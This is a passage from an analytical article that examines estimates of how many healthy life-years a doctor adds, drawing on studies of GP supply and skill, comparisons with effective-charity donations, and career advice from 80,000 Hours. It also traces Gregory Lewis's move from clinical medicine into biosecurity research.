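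A more basic problem with converting a salary into QALYs is that, if the NHS has a fixed budget, the £70,000 that pays a new doctor would otherwise have paid for something else. At £10,000 per QALY, it would have bought seven QALYs a year without the new doctor. The doctor increases the total only by doing more good than the next-best use of the money. The English research suggests that extra health spending is worth more than Lewis assumed, but it does not show that a person who chooses medicine adds 300 QALYs.

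### Comparing places with more and fewer doctors

Gravelle, Morris and Sutton (2006), in *Are general practitioners good for you?*, estimated that an additional general practitioner (GP) in England costs between £527 and £5,740 per QALY gained. Their 2008 version, *Are family physicians good for you?*, used survey answers from 49,541 people in 351 local authorities.

Their main instrument was the way the NHS paid GPs. Practices received a fee for each registered patient that depended on the patient's age. Areas with higher average fees attracted more GPs, but the average fee should not affect a resident's health after adjusting for the resident's own age. They also used house prices. As Healthcare Economist's *Are family physicians good for you* (2008) explains, GPs' pay did not rise with the local cost of living, so expensive areas were less attractive to them.

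The association between the supply of GPs and health was positive but not significant without an instrument. It was significant and much larger when the researchers used the age-related fees as the instrument. On that estimate, 10 percent more GPs raised the proportion of people reporting very good health by 6 percent. To check the instruments, the researchers tested whether the supply of GPs appeared to affect people's ethnicity, which it cannot do, and found no effect.

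If a GP costs about as much as Lewis's average doctor, the estimates imply between 12 and 133 QALYs a year. The top of this range is not believable, since it is about five times the average doctor's share of everything medicine does. Even the bottom is almost five times Lewis's 2.5. But the outcome measured is people's own opinion of their health, and the average age of an area could affect health in ways the researchers did not measure.

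A study followed 3,142 counties in the United States from 2005 to 2015. After adjusting for income, education, smoking and other factors, it found that ten more primary care physicians per 100,000 people were associated with 51.5 more days of life expectancy (95 percent interval 29.5 to 73.5). Ten more specialists per 100,000 were associated with 19.2 more days.

A gain of 51.5 days for each of 100,000 people adds up to about 14,100 years of life. Spread over lifetimes of about 78 years, that is 181 life years annually. Dividing by ten physicians gives about 18 life years per physician per year, with an interval of 10 to 26. The same calculation gives almost 7 for a specialist. Lewis's table lists only 3 DALYs for an American doctor, even though DALYs also count illness.

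The researchers' figures for deaths give a lower estimate. Ten more primary care physicians per 100,000 people were associated with about 63 fewer deaths per million from heart disease, cancer and respiratory disease combined, or 0.63 fewer deaths per physician per year. If each of these people lived another 10 to 15 years, each physician would add 6 to 9 life years per year. This estimate leaves out other causes of death, but it doesn't assume that the population has the same age structure as a lifetime table. It is still at least twice Lewis's figure.

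Physicians may move to counties that are becoming healthier for other reasons, which could still explain these results. The researchers tried to deal with this by using an American programme that forgives part of the student debt of doctors in public service. The same sum goes further in a cheap county, so changes in local prices should affect where physicians settle. This method raised the estimate to 88.9 days, but with an interval of 15.6 to 162.2, and changes in local prices may also reflect economic changes that affect health. When the researchers counted nurse practitioners and physician assistants along with doctors, the gain fell from the original estimate to 36.4 days and was no longer significant. This gives some support to Lewis's concern about other staff, although the drop was about 30 percent rather than half.

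The English and American results raise a problem for Lewis's prediction. Wealth makes doctors look too useful in comparisons between countries, but within one country they can look less useful than they are if the health service sends doctors and money to places with more illness. Correcting for this raises the estimate. Few studies do so, according to *Primary care supply and quality of care in England*.

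The best recent evidence in Lewis's favour comes from Brazil, where the Mais Médicos ("More Doctors") programme sent physicians to areas that lacked them. *More Doctors, better health?* compares areas that received doctors with weighted combinations of other areas chosen to resemble them. The estimated effect on mortality was very close to zero for both the programme's doctors and other primary care physicians. Mortality fell most in areas that were more rural, had fewer nurses and had more people in extreme poverty, but these patterns were weak.

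This result also fits poorly with Lewis's model, which predicts much larger benefits where doctors are scarce, and it differs from the Nigerian experiment, in which mortality fell. Primary care may improve health without preventing many deaths within a few years. In the RAND experiment, for example, free care lowered blood pressure.

So far, better methods have not steadily reduced the estimate. For an additional GP in a rich country, most of these results are above 2.5 DALYs a year, and several are above the 5 that Lewis had before adjusting for wealth. None comes from an experiment that randomly assigned doctors to places in a rich country, so they give more reason to doubt his confidence about which way future corrections will go than to replace his figure.

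### Better doctors

If the number of medical school places is fixed, an applicant's contribution depends on being a better doctor than the person they displace. In his third article for 80,000 Hours, Lewis argues that even excellent doctors add only modestly more than average ones, because nobody can do a heart transplant in half an hour and good medicine mostly means following the usual protocol. He imagines a surgeon whose transplant patients die 2 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. Judged by death rate, this surgeon is "10 times better", but saves only 18 more patients in every 100.

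Still, 18 in 100 is very large compared with Lewis's other figures. With ten transplants a year, the surgeon would save 1.8 more patients than an average replacement. If each lived ten more years in good health, that would be 18 DALYs a year, compared with the one DALY that Lewis allows for becoming a doctor. Triage protects urgent patients when a hospital loses a doctor, but a better doctor gets better results with those patients too. Someone 10 percent better than the applicant they displace might therefore add a tenth of the average doctor's 26 DALYs a year, about as much as Lewis's regression gives for an additional doctor. That assumes skill improves every result in proportion, and other staff deserve credit for some of the 26 DALYs.

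Ginja, Riise and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Doctor Matter?*, tried to measure how much GPs differ. When a Norwegian GP retires or cuts their patient list, a computer randomly assigns the affected patients to other local GPs with room. The researchers followed more than 92,000 reassigned people. Among those aged 55 and over, they compared death rates over the next two years between patients who had previously had the same GP.

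They report that a GP one standard deviation better than average raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by 15.7 percentage points. This cannot be literally true for a typical patient, because only about 3 percent of these patients died within two years. Even the estimated gain from moving from the median GP to one at the 75th percentile, 4.9 points, is larger than that risk of death. To compare GPs who never shared a source of patients, the estimates rely on chains of other GPs, and errors can build up along these chains. Several checks for statistical noise found no noticeable problem, but the mismatch with the death rate remains.

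A different result from the same study is easier to believe. Among patients who died during the study period, those with a GP one standard deviation better died 4.14 months later. A Norwegian GP has about 1,100 patients, of whom roughly nine would die each year at the national death rate. An extra 4.14 months for each of them is about three life years annually. The conversion is rough, and looking only at patients who died may distort the result, but it again suggests that a moderate difference in skill could matter as much as the additional doctor in Lewis's estimate.

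Lewis also argues that applicants cannot know in advance whether they will be exceptional, and the Norwegian results support him. The GPs' age, sex, specialisation and style of practice together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in measured quality, and patients' online ratings were unrelated to it.

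## Donations, career advice and Lewis's change of career

In his 2023 article for 80,000 Hours, Lewis assessed whether medicine had been a good choice by comparing a doctor's work with his own donations.

### Clinical work and donations

In his first year on the wards, Lewis averted perhaps 2.5 DALYs, or about 0.1 lives. He calls this generous, because new doctors contribute less than experienced ones and he cannot remember a dramatic rescue that depended on him. He had joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and that year he donated about £10,000. Half went to global health charities and half to more speculative research, which he leaves out of the calculation. The £5,000 for global health was worth about $8,000 at the time. At $5,000 per life, a figure he took from the charity evaluator GiveWell, it saved 1.6 lives, almost 20 times as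 many as his work did.

This result would hold even if the figure of 2.5 were far off. At 30 DALYs per life, the donation averted 48 DALYs. The study of American counties implies that a primary care physician saves about 18 life years annually, and even the average doctor's share of medicine's total benefit is only about 26 DALYs.

GiveWell's cost estimates also account for what other donors would have done. In GiveWell's (2021) example from Guinea, $4,500 bought about 1,000 mosquito nets. People used 795 of them, which protected 1,431 people and prevented an estimated 1.3 deaths. GiveWell reduces this to one death because the donation leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere. Lewis made no similar correction to his 2.5 DALYs, so if anything the comparison favours the doctor.

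According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. At these prices, $8,000 saves between 1.5 and 2.3 lives.

The 2012 version estimated that the best charities could provide a QALY for about £16. Lewis's 2023 figure is $167 per DALY, or about £104 at the exchange rate he used. He thinks the figure rose partly because donors have already funded the cheapest opportunities and partly because evaluators now estimate costs better. Over the same period, his estimate of a doctor's impact fell from 600 QALYs to 100 DALYs. The two changes almost cancel out, so a British medical career was worth a donation of about £9,600 in 2012 and about £10,400 in 2023.

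In his third article for 80,000 Hours, Lewis puts the 2023 figure at $17,000 for a 40-year career in the UK. A career in India is worth $93,000, one in Kenya $413,000 and one in Burundi $940,000. Most of the people these charities save are small children, who lose more than 30 healthy years if they die. Counting 40 DALYs for each of them would lower the UK figure to $12,500.

Lewis concludes that a donor could do as much good as a doctor in the poorest country in the world. Giving $940,000 over a career comes to about $23,500 a year, and the average American doctor earns about $200,000 a year. But this conclusion is less secure than the one for Britain. On Lewis's corrected curve, before any adjustment for wealth, a doctor in Burundi averts 1,391 DALYs a year, which is worth over $9 million over a career. Lewis told Stafforini that a British doctor earns around £2.5 million in a lifetime,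 or $4 million at the same exchange rate. Even if the true figure for Burundi were half the curve's, an ordinary British doctor could not match it by donating everything they earned.

Lewis could give away £10,000 because the NHS was paying him, and he could keep practising while he donated. The comparison is therefore a reason for a doctor to stop practising only if another job would allow larger donations or do more good directly. The other job would not have to be much better, though. At $5,000 per life, averting 2.5 DALYs costs about $417, so a doctor could make up for the lost clinical work by moving to a job that lets them give an extra $417 a year.

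### The estimate in books and career guides

Stafforini interviewed Lewis as research for *Doing Good Better* (2015) by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Lewis estimated a doctor's effect at about 200 DALYs per career, or six lives. His story appears in two chapters of the book.

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review of the book, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes how MacAskill used this kind of reasoning. Suppose a doctor in a poor country saves 300 lives over 40 years. Another doctor would have saved most of them anyway. Someone in finance who gives $50,000 a year for mosquito nets over the same period, at $3,400 per life saved, would save about 580 people who would otherwise have died. At GiveWell's current estimate of the cost per life saved by nets, the total drops to about 360. That is still more than 300, but the case for finance now depends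 mainly on the claim that another doctor would take the job.

80,000 Hours had already retreated from a stronger version of that claim. MacAskill used to argue that the harm a banker does is morally irrelevant, because another banker would do the same harm. By 2015, Srinivasan reports, he and his colleagues had conceded that it is hard to know what would happen otherwise, and that a person who goes into banking probably increases the number of bankers. MacAskill stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thought caused direct harm. Todd's 2012 market model likewise implied that a person who goes into medicine probably increases the number of doctors. But replacement is a stronger argument in medicine than in banking, because banks have no fixed number of places to fill.

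In *Errata for Doing Good Better*, MacAskill corrects many of the book's figures but none about doctors. He also credits Brian Tomasik as one of the first to write about replaceability in career choice.

80,000 Hours has used Lewis's work for years in its career guide, which is now also a book by Todd. In May 2026, Todd told the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that a doctor in the UK saves about one life per ten years of work. He called the estimate uncertain to within an order of magnitude. The table gives the main published figures, with Todd's converted to a 40-year career.

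| Published | Healthy years per career | Lives | Corrections included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Lewis and Todd | 600 | 20 | Diminishing returns, replacement |
| 2015, interview with Stafforini | 200 | 6 | Diminishing returns, wealth and other confounders |
| 2016 or later, older 80,000 Hours guide | 140 | 5 | Diminishing returns and, according to the guide, shared credit |
| 2023, Lewis's regression | 100 | 3 | Diminishing returns, wealth and other confounders |
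| 2023, Lewis's final guess | 40 | 1 to 2 | As above, plus shared credit and replacement |
| 2026, current 80,000 Hours guide | 100 | 3 | According to the guide, all of these |
| 2026, Todd on EconTalk | 120 | 4 | According to Todd, all of these |

The current 80,000 Hours guide contains a mistake. It gives four reasons why a doctor's effect is smaller than people expect, including that doctors share the credit with others and that another applicant would have taken their place, and presents 100 healthy years as the result of "putting all of these factors together". But Lewis reaches 100 before correcting for either of those two factors. A reader deciding whether to apply to medical school therefore sees a figure two to four times as high as the one Lewis would give.

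The published figures vary more for poorer countries. The guide gives a range of 2 to 10 times for rural India or Nigeria, which comes to 6 to 30 lives. Lewis's table implies 56 times for Burundi, and MacAskill's factor for a very poor country was about 100. These figures are partly for different places, but 80,000 Hours attributes its range to the graph of DALYs against doctors. On Lewis's corrected curve, a doctor in a place with 40 doctors per 100,000 people does about 39 times as much as one in Britain. The guide may include a discount for wealth, but it does not mention one.

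80,000 Hours also uses the estimate as a baseline for comparison with people who did far more good. Its main medical example is David Nalin, who showed that patients with cholera could drink a solution of salt and glucose instead of receiving it through a drip. The therapy has saved over 50 million lives, or about 1.25 million a year. If Nalin brought it forward by five months, he saved about 500,000 lives, more than 100,000 times as many as an ordinary doctor.

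The five months are "just a guess", according to a note in the guide. A reader of the older edition also objected that a large team developed the therapy. 80,000 Hours reduces an ordinary doctor's figure because nurses and hospitals share the credit, but it does not do the same for Nalin. Even with only a hundredth of the credit, he would have saved over 1,000 times as many people as the ordinary doctor. The comparison is less useful for choosing a career, because nobody could have known in advance which young doctor would make the discovery.

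### Objections to reasoning this way

Srinivasan's main objection would stand even if all the numbers were right. She writes that marginal and counterfactual thinking "frees us from the specificity of ourselves", because it no longer matters who does the good. In her view, what you do with your life matters morally, as well as what happens because of it. On this view, you should stay with a bereaved friend because they are your friend, without working out whether you could do more good elsewhere. A doctor might feel the same about patients.

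80,000 Hours partly accepts this. In its current guide, it asks readers to cultivate good character and respect other people's rights as well as make a difference. But it argues that careers that meet the first two conditions still differ so much in impact that impact should decide between them. Srinivasan would presumably object that loyalty to particular people is more than a test that a career passes or fails. Lewis's estimate can't settle this disagreement, but a doctor who shares Srinivasan's view might still want to use it to see how much health would be lost if they left.

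She also complains that these calculations assume everyone else will carry on as before. Lewis concedes in a note to his second article that if everybody who wanted to be a doctor in the UK read his work and chose something else, an additional doctor could eventually do a lot more good. On his corrected curve, the next doctor would avert about 11 DALYs a year instead of 5 if a third of British doctors left, and about 42 if two-thirds left. Lewis doubts that his work will persuade so many people, and for a single reader the current number of doctors is the right one to use. An adviser with a large audience would have to watch that number, particularly because new doctors take years to train.

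Roberts also argued to Todd that medical visits can matter even when they save no lives. When his wife hurt herself stepping off a kerb in London, a man at an NHS clinic told her she was fine, which "was nice". Roberts thinks anyone who takes a scarce place at medical school should try to be a kinder doctor than the person they displaced. Todd agreed that kindness is important but replied that people should also think about the biggest problems facing the world.

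Kindness could matter more than Todd's reply suggests. Suppose a GP has 5,000 consultations a year, and being unusually kind gives patients two more hours of healthy life per consultation. That adds up to 1.1 healthy years annually, slightly more than Lewis's final guess for everything a doctor contributes. The two-hour figure is invented, but benefits too small to measure could double an estimate this low. Even then, the total would be far below the 48 DALYs from Lewis's donation.

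Doctors may also object that the estimate undercounts advice and prevention. This is a fair criticism of an inventory of treatments, although Bunker and colleagues did include screening and vaccination. It applies less to the comparison between countries, because if doctors persuade people to stop smoking, fewer people fall ill and the country's DALYs go down, even if nobody recorded the advice. However, Lewis's regression holds sanitation and education constant, so it leaves out whatever doctors do to improve either.

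### Advice for people who are already doctors

High Impact Medicine, a group for medical students and doctors who want to do more good, discusses Lewis's articles in its eight-week reading course. Its founders noticed that medics lose interest easily when they hear early on that their career does little good, so they emphasise what doctors can do alongside clinical work.

Lewis replied that this was "strategically misguided". He thinks the best options usually involve leaving the profession "sooner rather than later", and that someone willing to work outside medicine can expect to do 10 to 100 times as much good. The founders answered that they do not encourage school-leavers to study medicine, and that many doctors will not or cannot change career. Lewis found this evasive. He argued that if medicine is a poor choice for a 17-year-old applicant, someone has to explain why it is a good one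 for an 18-year-old in the first year of the course.

Lewis's own estimate partly explains this, because he halves it for applicants but not for current medical students. But the applicant's figure is very small, so doubling it for a student matters little if the alternative is even ten times better.

Probably Good, which also gives career advice, and High Impact Medicine jointly advise doctors who are committed to clinical work to consider well-paid specialities, donate to effective charities, or split their time between the clinic and something else. They also say that many people's best options lie outside clinical work, and suggest medical research, public health, biosecurity and founding nonprofits. One reader disagreed with the premise, commenting that good doctors are extremely scarce and that several people doing important work were held back by illnesses nobody had treated properly.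 A doctor who got such patients back to work might do far more good than an average over the whole population suggests.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people changed career because of Lewis's estimate. The only change of career that 80,000 Hours attributes to it is Lewis's own. In its first six months, High Impact Medicine knew of at least four members who had taken a giving pledge and at least three who had changed direction because of the group. Of the 42 participants who completed a survey after the course, 83 percent reported a moderate or major effect on how they thought about their careers. But the course covered much more than the estimate, and the survey had no comparison group. Lewis lists ten people with medical backgrounds who he thinks do far more good than they would have done in clinical practice, but he doesn't suggest that his work persuaded them. Todd told Roberts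 that hundreds of readers of his book have pledged a tenth of their income, which is a different decision from changing career.

### Lewis's own career

At first, Lewis planned to stay in medicine and give more. By the 2015 interview, he was donating about half his income and still living slightly better than he had as a student. He considered choosing a well-paid speciality, since consultants' earnings in the UK vary about threefold, mostly depending on how much private work they can do. But if most of the good he did came from his salary, he might do more good in a higher-paid job outside medicine, and some other kind of direct work might be better than either.

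He moved into public health instead. The Org's *Gregory Lewis* lists junior hospital posts in Milton Keynes and Oxford, then a public health training post in the east of England. In October 2017 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Gregory Lewis* lists him in a mathematical ecology group, where he used mathematical biology to study the risks of advancing biotechnology. *Information hazards in biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) discusses how to handle biological findings that could help somebody cause harm, such as those from research on modified mousepox and H5N1 flu viruses.

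His current job is unclear. The Org still lists him at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and as a forecaster for the company Good Judgment. On an online forum, he describes his interests as "mostly bio", with some forecasting and statistics. He published *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) there in August 2026, arguing that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size.

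The estimate gives good support to Lewis's decision to leave clinical work, because it implies that the health service lost little when he left. But it gives no reason to choose biosecurity in particular. That choice depends on how likely a catastrophic pandemic is, how much one more researcher reduces the risk, and whether somebody else would have done the same research. The case for biosecurity does not have to multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future people, which is the kind of argument Srinivasan criticises. A year of Lewis's research would match the 1.6 lives saved by his £5,000 donation if it had about a one in six million chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill ten million people.

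That is a low bar, but nobody can measure whether a researcher has cleared it. Research on dangerous pathogens can also increase the risk, a problem that Lewis and his co-authors examined in 2019. Lewis makes no calculation for biosecurity in his articles about doctors, and writes only that he hopes and expects it to be better than earning to give.
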